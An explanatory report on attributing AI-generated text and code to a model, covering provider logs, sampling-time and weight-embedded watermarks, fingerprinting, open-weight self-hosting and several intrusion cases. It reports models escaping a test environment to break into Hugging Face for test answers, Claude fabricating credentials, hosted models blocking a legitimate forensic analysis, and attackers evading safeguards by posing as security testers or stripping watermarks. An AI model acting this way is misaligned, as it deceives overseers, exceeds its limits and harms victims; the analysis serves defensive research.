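# Open-weight and self-hosted AI models and the limits of tracing output to its source

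## What it takes to trace AI output to a model

AI attribution means working out which AI model produced a text, an image or a piece of code. *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (2025) defines attribution as tracing text back to its origin. If that origin is a company that serves a language model, the task is to distinguish the company's text from text by people and by anyone else's models. The evidence can come from records the company keeps, a hidden pattern it adds to the output, or traits typical of the model's output. All of this evidence is easiest to get when the company that built the model also runs it. Many capable models are now available as files that anyone can download and run in private, and there is much less evidence for tracing their output.

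Suppose an investigator has a phishing letter that tricked an employee into giving up a password and the malware the attacker then installed, and wants to know which model wrote them. A real case suggests how far those two items alone might take the inquiry. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a Python script that bypassed the second login step of a popular system-administration tool and that criminals meant to use in a mass attack. The analysts had high confidence that an AI model had helped find and weaponize the flaw. The script was full of tutorial-style notes, followed a textbook layout, and included a severity score that a model had evidently made up. The analysts did not believe that the model was Google's own Gemini, and they named no other.

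Parties to an international agreement on AI would want to know which model was used, not only that AI was involved. Suppose states agree that nobody may use AI to attack hospital networks. A state alleging a breach would need evidence that the attackers used an AI model. It would also have to show which model they used, because that helps identify the developer, the host and the government responsible under the agreement.

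### Logs, watermarks and fingerprints

A provider log is a company's record of accounts, prompts and responses on a model it serves. It is the only one of these signals that can lead directly to a customer, but the provider must have kept the record, be able to search it for the letter or the code, and hand over the result, willingly or under a court order. Pooled accounts can also hide the user. Google Threat Intelligence Group found a China-linked group using relay software that pools many Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts, so a log entry identifies an account in the pool and not the person typing. Sometimes the user's machine also holds a copy of the prompts. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, analysed prompt logs that Cisco's Talos security team had collected from attackers' own machines. Some malware also includes the model's name in its requests. For example, an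 Android program called PROMPTSPY sends a description of the victim's screen to one particular Gemini model, named in the request, and acts on the reply.

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider deliberately adds to a model's output. To trace text this way, the provider must add the watermark as the model writes, and whoever holds the secret key must later agree to test for it. Anthropic has committed to marking text from every Claude model launched in the EU from 2 August 2026. InfoQ (2026) reports that the mark covers the web service, the programming interface, Claude Code and partner clouds, and that it encodes nothing about the customer or the prompt. A positive test on the phishing letter would therefore identify Anthropic as the provider, but only Anthropic's log could link the letter to an account. The investigator might also have to ask for the test, because according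 to Timewell (2026), Anthropic's detector was still in private preview in early November, a month after OpenAI had announced text watermarking for ChatGPT and Codex in the EU.

A model fingerprint is a trait of a model's writing that no one deliberately added. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) also distinguishes naturally occurring signals from deliberately embedded ones. Fingerprinting requires some knowledge of how the candidate models write, but no cooperation from the provider, and it now works surprisingly well on prose. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) first tested whether models could tell if a person or an AI had written a text. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of the fully AI-written documents and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones.

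They then tested whether the detecting models could identify which AI wrote a text. The test set contained stories, news articles and op-eds by 34 models from 11 labs, and the detecting models saw one text at a time with no list of candidates. The three best detectors named the right lab for about 98% or more of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For texts from the other eight labs, the best of the three was right 35% of the time. Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest detector, correctly named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026.

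Desai and colleagues found that the best detectors wrongly attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, two Chinese models with downloadable weights, to Anthropic's Claude. They consider this consistent with reports that the Chinese labs trained their models on Claude's output. In a treaty dispute, the same error would wrongly blame an American company for a breach. The researchers also found that many other errors occurred because detectors attributed text from unfamiliar models to familiar labs.

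Detectors built to identify the source model also have limits. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, trained one that picks the right source 74% of the time when both the subject area and the model version differ from those in its training data. An investigator would face similar conditions. Because the detector is wrong about one time in four, its result is a lead but hardly proof. A letter in another language may be even harder to trace, since *Every Model Leaves a Trace* cites results in which attribution did not carry over reliably between languages.

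The evidence is patchier for code. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes a classifier that distinguishes between programs written by closely related models, such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, with more than 97% accuracy. An investigator has a harder problem because they have no short list of candidate models. The malware may also have lost its most telling features. In *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope*, an interview with Zorz (2026), the threat analyst Lindsay Kaye listed the signs that make a script look AI-written to her: a comment on every function in the same format, log messages with uniform structure and good grammar, and the occasional emoji. Compiling a program into machine code discards the comments. The log messages can survive, but an analyst who works backwards from the compiled file recovers only a rough version of the original code,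 and deliberate scrambling makes it rougher. Any signs that remain suggest only that AI wrote the code, not which model.

### How a sampling-time watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. Its vocabulary typically holds 50,000 tokens or more. At each step the model computes a score, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a function known as softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. For token k with logit l(k):

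p(k) = exp(l(k)) / Σ exp(l(i)), summed over all tokens i in the vocabulary

Ordinary code then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. A sampling-time watermark changes that code, which is separate from the model's weights (the billions of trained numbers that make up the model).

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known version. Before each draw, the software puts the previous token through a hash function, which turns any input into a fixed but random-looking number. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) describes a keyed form, in which a secret key also goes into the hash. The number seeds a random split of the vocabulary into a "green" list, which holds a share γ of all tokens, and a "red" list, which holds the rest. The software adds a constant δ to the logit of every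 green token, applies softmax and draws as usual. The split changes with the previous token, so no particular word is green throughout the text and readers don't notice the watermark.

How hard this pushes depends on how much choice the model had. If the green tokens together held probability g before the bias, then by a formula in *Beyond Heuristic Tuning* (2026) they hold

g′ = e^δ g / (e^δ g + 1 − g)

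afterwards. Take δ = 2. Where many continuations are plausible and the green quarter of the vocabulary holds a quarter of the probability, its share rises from 0.25 to about 0.71. Now take a place where the next word is all but certain, such as "Obama" after "Barack", and suppose that the certain word is red and the green tokens hold 1% between them. The bias lifts them to about 7%, and the model nearly always writes "Obama" regardless. This keeps the text sensible, but it also means that predictable text carries very little watermark. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give a standard line of code, a loop that adds up the entries of an array, as an example of a sequence that people and models would complete identically. The phishing letter is a much better subject for this test than the malware. Raising δ strengthens the mark, at the price of more distorted text.

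To test the letter, the key holder recomputes the green list at every position and counts how many tokens fall on it. The model itself is not necessary. Say that the letter runs to 200 tokens and γ is a quarter. Someone who knew nothing of the lists would hit green about 50 times. The count comes to 90. The z-statistic expresses the excess in standard deviations:

z = (90 − 50) / √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75) = 40 / 6.12 ≈ 6.5

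Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of z > 4, which unmarked text passes by chance about 3 times in 100,000. For this letter, 75 green tokens would have been enough. The z-test relies on a bell curve approximation, which somewhat overstates the evidence this far from the average. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) uses the exact binomial distribution instead, which puts the probability of 90 or more green tokens occurring by chance at about 7 in ten billion. The bell curve gives a figure about twenty times smaller, but either is small enough for an investigator's purposes.

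Such a detector has a true-positive rate, the share of marked texts it catches, and a false-positive rate, the share of unmarked texts it wrongly flags. A lower threshold raises both, so a true-positive rate means little without the matching false-positive rate. In a test with half the vocabulary green, δ = 2 and texts of 200 tokens, Kirchenbauer and colleagues caught 98.4% of marked texts at the z = 4 threshold. Researchers often report results at a false-positive rate of 5%, which is fine for comparing methods, but an investigator who screened 1,000 unmarked letters at that rate would wrongly flag about 50.

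Light editing does not remove the watermark. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider a strict variant that never allows a red token. If an attacker who knows the lists changes 200 of a text's 1,000 tokens in the most damaging way, 600 green tokens remain, compared with the 500 expected by chance, and z is still 6.3. But all of this assumes that the writer had to accept the tokens the provider's software sampled.

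### Open weights and what users do to them

A closed model's weights are private, and users can reach the model only through interfaces the developer controls. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a report by the UK's AI Security Institute, uses "open-weight" for models whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Self-hosting means running a model on hardware the user owns, rents or otherwise controls, without going through the developer's service. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* that a user with the weights can see the unbiased probabilities and sample from them directly. The user can therefore turn off a watermark applied during sampling by changing the sampling routine, which takes no skill in statistics. A developer who wants the watermark to remain when others run the model has to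 build it into the weights, a separate technique with its own problems.

Users also modify the models they download. The released model that a modified version derives from is its base model. Fine-tuning trains a model further, often on text from one field, which changes its weights and behaviour. Because updating every weight takes a lot of computing power, many people instead train a low-rank adapter, a small set of adjustments that they apply on top of the original weights.

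Quantization stores each weight with fewer digits of precision so that a large model fits on modest hardware. Pruning sets some of the weights to zero, also to save memory. Both aim to leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Merging combines the weights of two or more models into a new one, for instance to combine one model's skill at mathematics with another's skill at prose. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, called the teacher, which passes on behaviour but not weights. This complicates tracing by style, since the distilled model can write like its teacher. The inherited behaviour can also help with tracing. The detector that Ko and colleagues built identified the known teacher of every distilled model they tried.

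### Where the model runs

Which signals an investigator can hope for depends mostly on who operates the computer.

| Where the model runs | Log of prompts and responses | Sampling-time watermark | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | Developer holds it | Present if the developer adds one | Yes |
| Open-weight model on a third party's service | Host may hold one; developer has none | Only if the host adds one | Yes, but the host may have modified the model |
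| Open-weight model on rented hardware | Normally none beyond what the user saves | User's choice | Yes, unless fine-tuning has blurred it |
| Open-weight model on owned hardware | None beyond what the user saves | User's choice | Yes, unless fine-tuning has blurred it |

For tracing purposes, a third party's service running an open-weight model is closer to the developer's own service than to self-hosting, because someone other than the user runs the sampling software and sees the prompts. Hosts differ in whether they keep records and whether they answer to a court that the investigator can reach. For closed models on partner clouds, the developer's watermark may still apply. InfoQ reports that Claude's does, just as it does on Anthropic's own site.

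A cloud company that rents out hardware knows who paid for the machine and when it ran, but it does not normally record what a customer's program wrote. If the attacker owns the hardware, there is no rental account either. AISI notes that privately hosted models send no data back to their developers, and that a developer who releases a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. The investigator is then left with the style of the letter and whatever survived of the malware's source code after compiling. Only the machine itself could add much more, since its disk may hold saved prompts and a copy of the weights that statisticians can compare with known base models.

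## The main views on whether open-weight use can be traced

An investigator has little to go on if an attacker wrote a phishing letter with an open-weight model at home. People who work on AI policy, watermarking and computer security disagree about how serious this problem is and whether anyone can fix it. Much of their writing is about whether a developer can monitor its users and prevent misuse. Monitoring happens while a model is in use, but tracing starts afterwards, from a text or a program, and could in principle succeed for output that nobody monitored. An argument about monitoring therefore applies to tracing only by inference.

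### Release as a permanent loss

According to AISI, the developer's loss of control is permanent and extends to safeguards inside the model, because users can often easily reverse refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this permanence with two OpenAI models. OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an April 2025 update had made the model excessively flattering. The company could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

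Casper and colleagues add that open models are often modified many times, by different people in different countries, which makes it harder to determine who is accountable for a harm. This is close to the question of attribution, though both they and AISI are mainly concerned with monitoring and misuse. The limits on monitoring also affect attribution, because a developer that cannot see how people use its model has no record of that use for an investigator to request.

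Kang Lee of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, argues in *Dark models* (2026) that attacks with Chinese AI are harder to trace and stop than attacks with Anthropic's or OpenAI's models, because the Chinese companies do not report criminal incidents that involve their products. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, went further in an interview for Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. He predicted in April 2026 that open-weight models would take about six months to catch up at finding software bugs, and that every ransomware gang would then be able to exploit bugs "without leaving traces for law enforcement to find".

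Lee's reason differs from AISI's in a way that would matter to anyone drafting a treaty. If an attacker used a Chinese company's own website, the company may well have a log, which its government could agree to make it share. If the attacker downloaded the weights, no such log exists, so an agreement to share logs would not help.

All of this assumes that the provider's log was the evidence that mattered, and that nothing in the output, the weights or the attacker's surroundings can replace it. Stamos's version, in which an attack leaves no traces at all, also requires the attacker to be careful about servers, payments and accomplices as well as the model.

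### A watermark inside the weights

Researchers who watermark open models accept that usage logs are unavailable and try to preserve the watermark by moving it from the sampling software into the model's weights. Gloaguen and colleagues at ETH Zurich, and later papers such as *OpenMarkX* (2025), propose that the owner do this before release, so that ordinary sampling produces marked text. *OpenStamp* (2026) describes a way to do it by changing the unembedding layer, the last set of weights, which turns the model's internal state into a score for every token.

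A watermark built into a model's weights is useful to investigators because it does not require the user's cooperation or knowledge. A criminal who downloaded a marked model and ran it with standard software would unknowingly watermark the phishing letter it produced. To check for the watermark, the developer would need only to have kept the key, not to have served the model or kept any record. Casper and colleagues emphasize how much developers can no longer control after release, but they also include provenance and forensics among the technical problems they want researchers to work on.

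Such a watermark identifies the model, not its user. If the letter tested positive for the watermark of a model downloaded three million times a month, the police would be hardly any closer to an arrest. The result might still be useful to a government that suspects a breach of an AI agreement, because knowing the model would help it identify the developer.

The approach depends on what Gloaguen and colleagues call durability, meaning that the watermark survives when users fine-tune, compress or merge the model. Later researchers have focused on durability, as the title of *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) suggests. The developer also has to choose to add the watermark before release, because nobody can recall the copies of an unmarked model. An attacker who knows which models carry a watermark can pick one that doesn't, so a single capable unmarked model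 may be enough to defeat the scheme. *OpenStamp* also leaves detection with statistical guarantees to future work. Without such guarantees, an expert witness could not say how often the test would identify the wrong model.

### Investigating the attack and not the model

Investigators identified many hackers who wrote their tools by hand, even though no company kept a log of that work. They followed servers, domain names and money, seized machines and talked to informants. Lee describes how the US Justice Department, on 26 August 2026, seized the domains behind QScan, a platform for scanning networks, and QTRouter, a relay for the attackers' traffic. A contractor group had built both while working for a company in Nanjing whose clients included China's Ministry of State Security and the People's Liberation Army. The authorities traced the scanning tool to the ministry without any watermark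 or prompt log. On this view, an AI model is one more tool, and an investigator who can find the people behind an attack does not much need to know which model they used.

Tom Uren, who writes the security newsletter Seriously Risky Business, holds a similar but more pessimistic view. *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting* (Uren, 2026), which Lawfare also carried, discusses a Chinese espionage group that used AI to expand its stock of malware. The security company Bitdefender still tied seven malware families to the group, but Uren expects that grouping attacks by actor, the usual first step in attribution, will become a lot harder. Uren also predicts that the group will replace the exposed tools relatively quickly, after which discovery, attribution and publication can begin again. Investigators would still be able to identify the attackers, but this would hurt the attackers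 less than it once did. Uren is writing about who made the malware, and it is a separate question whether the same methods can show that a group ran a particular open-weight model.

Open-weight use can sometimes be traced. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026) summarises a WIRED report on research by the security company CrowdStrike. All four groups had left their AI infrastructure openly accessible on web servers, so the researchers could look up which models they used. The groups mostly used versions of Claude, along with DeepSeek's open-weight models. For the DeepSeek models, this is about as good as evidence of use gets, and the researchers had it because the attackers were careless.

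Anyone relying on such methods has to assume that attackers who use AI will keep making mistakes and depending on things that someone can find and seize. QScan suited the old methods well because human engineers built it and its scattered machines reported to central domains, which the government could take over. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-weight models, were harder to trace. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they worked from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, with a command channel that moved itself around on public services. Rented computers can also mislead investigators, because the account holder may be another victim. Morris's *Chinese Hackers Are Running AI Inside Stolen Networks* reports Google's finding that hackers install open models on cloud networks they have broken into.

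### The months in which closed models lead

For now, the most capable models run on their developers' servers. AISI describes the months before an open model catches up as preparation time for defenders, and Just Security argues that Anthropic's decision to restrict its Mythos model "only buys time". Both are discussing access to dangerous abilities, not attribution, but the argument can be extended to attribution. While an ability exists only in closed models, anyone who uses it has to go through a company that can keep a log. If an attack were clearly beyond the abilities of every open model, that alone would narrow the possible sources to a few companies, each of which could search its records.

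The Hugging Face intrusion gives some idea of how a developer might identify a model when the victim cannot. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions but still did not know which model was behind them, or even whether it was closed or open. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruders were its own models. The company had been testing their hacking ability, with the usual restrictions reduced, when they escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI's security team had noticed the unusual activity internally. If a criminal had run an open-weight model on private hardware, no developer would have been able to come forward. The intrusion is a favourable case for tracing, though, because the developer was also the user. It shows little about how quickly a company could find one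 hostile customer among millions, or whether it would want to publish the result.

How long this advantage lasts depends on the capability lag, which is a matter of months. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. By late September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic report by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), had found strong abilities of the same kind in a Chinese open-weight model. The logs of closed providers can therefore help only with the newest abilities, and they permanently stop helping with each ability once an open model has it. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) thought in June that open models had already reached this point in hacking. Uren took a joint warning by the cybersecurity agencies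 of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) to mean that they no longer believed anyone could keep powerful offensive AI out of malicious hands.

The argument also depends on attackers using closed models when harder-to-trace alternatives exist. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), the security researcher Joshua Saxe considers attackers unlikely to depend on services where dedicated teams watch for and block them. An open model a few months behind may suit them better, since they can remove its safety training and train it further for attacks. However, the four groups that CrowdStrike studied mostly used Claude. This is evidence against Saxe's view, but perhaps weak evidence, because groups that leave their servers open to the public are probably also the ones least worried about a provider's logs.

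### Private use as a benefit

Defenders of open-weight models often grant that private use is hard to trace, but argue that the privacy is worth having. Their best recent example is Hugging Face's response to the intrusion it discovered. Its staff used AI agents to read the whole log of the attacker's actions and reconstruct the attack, which meant submitting large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. They first tried commercial models, which blocked the requests because the safety systems could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the attacker's data, including the stolen credentials in it, stayed within the company.

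Fortune (2026) found that Hugging Face's choice of a Chinese model attracted more attention than the attack itself. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a letter in the newsletter The Batch, presented the incident as a reversal of the usual warnings, since a closed model did the damage and an open one helped clean up. Boudier's *Be Ready Before the Attack* (2026) is a guide for companies that want a self-hosted model ready before they need it. Hugging Face recommended the same preparation, but said that its experience was no argument against safety measures on hosted models.

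OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders access to its models for security work. This may solve the problem of blocked requests without requiring open weights, but a company that uses a hosted model must still send its most sensitive data to someone else during a crisis.

The other main argument for open models is independence. AISI worries about their misuse, but also values the fact that a provider cannot change or withdraw a model that people depend on. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that restricting access concentrates power over AI in a few Silicon Valley companies. Saxe worries about dependence on China, and imagines a world in which models under Beijing's indirect control do 80% of the AI work in liberal democracies, including running commands on their servers. To prevent this, Saxe wants American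 companies to release stronger open models. Saxe concedes that this would give attackers "more capability in the shadows", but considers the risk worth taking.

How much untraceable use matters depends on how much harm attackers do with open models, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert has argued that people exaggerate that harm. In April, in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he admitted that an open model as capable as Mythos was a harder case than earlier scares, because weak digital infrastructure is already a real problem. In the autumn he nevertheless wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. GLM-5.3 had reached the same level, its weights had been public for over a month, and there was little public evidence that much had changed. He expected more incidents, but as an acceleration rather than a sudden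 jump.

Disclosures of critical software flaws then surged and reported hacks rose, in what some people called Black October. Lambert (2026) returned to the claim on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. He largely stood by it, but said he was nervous about it and was no cyber expert. He now expected an expensive and forced change in how the industry works with software, and was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for that. He still thought that finding a flaw was only one step towards doing harm. The research group Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from anyone who opened it in Firefox, but a real attacker would also have to set up such a page and get victims to visit it. He wrote that his view was closer to the idea that open models provide balance between offence and defence.

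Lambert infers modest harm from the shortage of public evidence, so his argument depends on attribution, which he does not discuss. If private use of open models is as hard to trace as AISI and Lee suggest, evidence tying attacks to open models would be scarce however many such attacks there were. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, noted in February that the US government had no systematic way to tell whether a cyberattack resulted from new AI capabilities or from conventional methods. A moderate increase in losses due to open models could therefore stay hidden, though a catastrophe could not, because total losses from hacking would still show up.

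### Where the views part

Some of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what a trace is for. A prosecutor wants a person, and can do without the model's name if a payment leads to a suspect. A state that accuses another of breaking an AI agreement may want the model and its developer, and might not care who typed the prompts. A watermark in the weights would be of real use to the state and of little use to the prosecutor. People also differ on how much tracing they would give up for privacy and independence, which no measurement will settle. But a good deal turns on questions of fact:

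- Does a watermark in the weights survive what users do to a model, and will the developers of the strongest open models add one?
- Without a watermark, does a modified model still write enough like its base model for a detector to recognise it?
- If the police seize a computer, can they prove which released model the weights on it came from?
- What do people who run models privately leave behind with download sites, hosting companies and payment services?
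- How long do closed models stay ahead in the abilities that matter, and do serious attackers use them in spite of the logs?

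## What investigators lose when there is no provider log

Anthropic's account of a 2025 espionage campaign shows what a company can learn from its own logs. Outsiders investigating later attacks had to work from other evidence, and comparing the cases gives a fair idea of what they missed. The comparison also suggests that open weights are only one reason investigators lack a log, and perhaps not yet the most common one.

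### What Anthropic learned from its own records

According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company noticed in mid-September 2025 that a group was using Claude Code to break into organisations in several countries. Claude Code is a programming agent that can run commands as well as write them. Anthropic called the group GTG-1002 and described it as sponsored by the Chinese state. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts as it identified them, notified victims and worked with the authorities.

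Anthropic notes that it can see only the use of Claude, so most of what it reports about the attack must come from its records of accounts, prompts and responses. It established the following:

- The attackers went after roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.
- They told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing their clients' defences.
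- After an operator entered a target, Claude mapped its systems, found and tested flaws, collected passwords, moved through the network, sorted the stolen data by intelligence value and wrote up the results for the next operator.
- People approved the step from scouting to attack, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take.
- Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. In one sequence it worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.
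- At its peak the group sent thousands of requests, at several operations per second, which is too fast for someone typing.
- Claude sometimes claimed to have passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a discovery.

Anthropic returned to the case in June 2026 with *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which describes how Claude got into one victim's internal cloud through a flaw in a public web server, took login keys and packaged tens of thousands of records. A person then directed the final download.

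The records were less useful for identifying the attackers. Anthropic does not explain how it connected the accounts to the Chinese state, and it published no prompts, account details or network addresses that an outsider could check. A government accused on this evidence could simply deny it. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives more of Anthropic's reasoning about a Russian espionage group. One operator spoke Russian and used the handle "JackPoterz", and the group's methods and targets fitted public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a group linked to Russian intelligence. Anthropic needed this outside knowledge, in addition to its log of the group's activity, to say who was behind it.

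The account in a provider's log can also belong to someone other than the attacker. The same report describes criminals who broke into organisations and stole their API keys, the codes that let a program use someone's account. They used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An investigator who traced that key through the log would first find its owner, who was also a victim.

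### What Dream recovered from the Taiwan intrusion

The Israeli security firm Dream had no provider's log when it studied an intrusion into Taiwanese government systems. Its main evidence was a 160-megabyte archive that it found online while tracking attackers, according to a Tom's Hardware report of 12 August 2026. The archive held 1,395 files that the attackers' tools had generated during the operation.

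Dream could reconstruct a lot from these files. *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the attackers launched 12 waves over four days, with up to eight AI agents working at once. The agents mapped 21 government systems, broke into at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. They then moved on to a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. The attackers had got past the model's safeguards by calling the work an authorised security test, much as GTG-1002 did.

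The archive even preserved some of the agents' dead ends. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* describes how the agents followed a link in the first portal's code to a documentation site and downloaded sample code for the national login system. They reviewed the samples, but this led to no confirmed break-in. Much simpler methods worked, such as guessing passwords from employee numbers. Dream's evidence of how the attack was carried out was about as detailed as Anthropic's.

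But Dream could not determine which model the agents had used. The attackers had built their system on Hermes and OpenClaw, two open-source agent frameworks. Such a framework passes instructions to a language model, runs the commands the model proposes and sends back the results. It can work with a closed model or an open-weight one, on a company's service or on the user's own machine. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* begins by saying that the hackers used open-source models, but only the frameworks are known to be open source. The pretext does not show whether the model was closed or open-weight either, because an attacker might need it with any model that still has its refusal training.

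The Taiwan case is therefore poor evidence that open weights prevent tracing. If the agents used a hosted model, some company may have a record of all four days, but Dream does not know which one to ask. It might still be worth sending the dates and some of the recovered commands to every large provider and asking each to search its records. OpenAI recognised its own models in the Hugging Face intrusion, though it had been running them itself.

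The attackers' identity is also uncertain. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) reports that Taiwan's digital ministry had spotted unusual activity in July through its own monitoring. Liu's *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* quotes the ministry's finding that the attack came from overseas, but the ministry named no country. Dream noticed that the operators' own messages were in simplified Chinese, which mainland China uses, while the stolen data was in Taiwan's traditional script, but it did not link the attack to a state. Tenable thinks the most likely culprit is a contractor close to the Chinese state or a patriotic hacker, with state sponsorship a close second. It also considered a false flag.

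A false flag is harder to rule out when the evidence comes from the attacker's own files. Attackers can delete, edit or plant files in their workspace, but they normally cannot change a provider's log. Tenable also points out that only Dream has published an analysis of the archive, so the Chinese link rests on one company's interpretation, as did the link Anthropic reported.

### How TeamT5 tied Chinese groups to DeepSeek

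Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports a broader finding from TeamT5, a Taiwanese firm that tracks hacking groups. TeamT5 concluded in August 2026 that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and malware development. Lee adds that the groups used DeepSeek and other open models to write exploit code and collect a thousand internet addresses. TeamT5's chief analyst considered DeepSeek fairly powerful and its safeguards against hacking very weak.

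TeamT5 tracks attackers and does not run the models, so it had no provider log to search and had to infer the model from what it could see of each group's activity. OODA Loop's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* notes that the researchers could not always identify the model, though they found DeepSeek's to be popular with hackers in general. CybersecAsia's *Chinese state-linked groups more than doubled cyberattacks using inexpensive open-source AI* (2026) reports that one group, Huapi, used a model only "believed to be DeepSeek", and that another, Slime22, used Claude Code. The research is decent evidence that Chinese groups like DeepSeek, but it would be much weaker evidence that a particular attack used DeepSeek's model.

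It also doesn't show how the groups accessed the model. "Open-source" describes how DeepSeek releases its models, which the company also offers through its own hosted service.

### Three kinds of missing log

Someone who says that an attacker's use of an open model left investigators without a log may mean any of three things:

- No log exists. The attacker ran the weights privately, and the only record is whatever the attacker's own software saved.
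- A third-party host has a log. The attacker used an open-weight model on another company's service, so the developer has no record but the host may have one.
- A company has a log but will not share it, or its government will not let it. The attacker used the developer's own service, and the obstacle is legal or political.

DeepSeek's hosted service does keep data. Estonia's cyber authority, RIA, notes in *Cyber menu 2025* that, according to its terms of use, the company collects data, trains its model on them and shares them with other service providers. It is unclear what DeepSeek keeps about any one attacker, or for how long, but an investigator would at least have somewhere to send a request.

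If the developer had never released the weights, an attacker who ran the model privately would have had to use somebody's service or choose another model, so the release caused investigators' loss. Keeping the weights closed would make no difference for an attacker on DeepSeek's own service, because DeepSeek would have the same log and the same reasons to keep it private.

Third-party hosting falls between the developer's own service and self-hosting. Once the weights are released, many companies in many countries can serve the same model, and the developer may not know which of them an attacker used. If investigators find the host, though, they face the ordinary problem of getting a company to produce its records.

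### A case with a known route to the model

The clearest evidence of how an attacker reached an open-weight model comes from Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. In July 2026, Unit 42 described a Chinese-speaking hacker in Zhuhai who used the Hermes agent with DeepSeek. The hacker told the agent over Telegram to start a file server. The agent started it in the hacker's home directory, which exposed the settings, access keys, target lists and session logs to the internet.

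The settings showed that the agent sent its requests straight to DeepSeek's own service, not to a downloaded copy of the model. The hacker reached Alibaba's Qwen in the same way, but used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex through a third-party relay, which Unit 42 thinks was meant to make the use harder to trace. The hacker also told Codex not to store responses on the local machine.

The local setting had emptied only the hacker's copy of the record, so OpenAI could still see the activity. The company told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests and that it had already disabled an account it believed belonged to the campaign. Unit 42 reports no similar check by DeepSeek, whose model did most of the AI work, and does not say that anyone asked for one.

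The exposed files were an incomplete substitute for DeepSeek's log. Unit 42 recovered a session from 7 May in which the agent looked for vulnerable software, gave up on one product, researched another and tried unsuccessfully to attack it. The researchers found no instructions from the hacker after the first one, and the session data stopped partway. They also saw signs of a mass attack, but the hacker had deleted the list of target machines, and their number is unknown. DeepSeek's log might have filled some gaps in the record of the agent's sessions, but not in the record of the attacks the hacker carried out by hand, which included all the confirmed thefts.

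| Case | How investigators identified the model | How the attackers reached it | What an outside investigator would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, 2025 (Anthropic) | Anthropic's own records | Anthropic's service | Anthropic's cooperation |
| Taiwan, July 2026 (Dream) | They could not | Unknown | The name of the model and its host, if it had one |
| Chinese state-affiliated groups (TeamT5) | Inference from the groups' activity, not always possible | Unclear for DeepSeek | DeepSeek's or a host's cooperation, unless the groups ran it privately |
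| Hacker in Zhuhai (Unit 42) | Settings and session logs on an exposed server | DeepSeek's own service; a relay for Claude Code and Codex | DeepSeek's cooperation; records from OpenAI, Anthropic and the relay |

In the Zhuhai case, open weights explain none of the missing evidence about DeepSeek. For Taiwan and TeamT5's groups, nobody can tell how much of it they explain, because the route to the model is unknown. Google's finding about open models on hacked cloud networks shows that private use does occur, and investigators then have to rely on the computer itself or on rental records. These cases are far too few to give a percentage, but they do not support the common assumption that an attack with a Chinese open model leaves no log.

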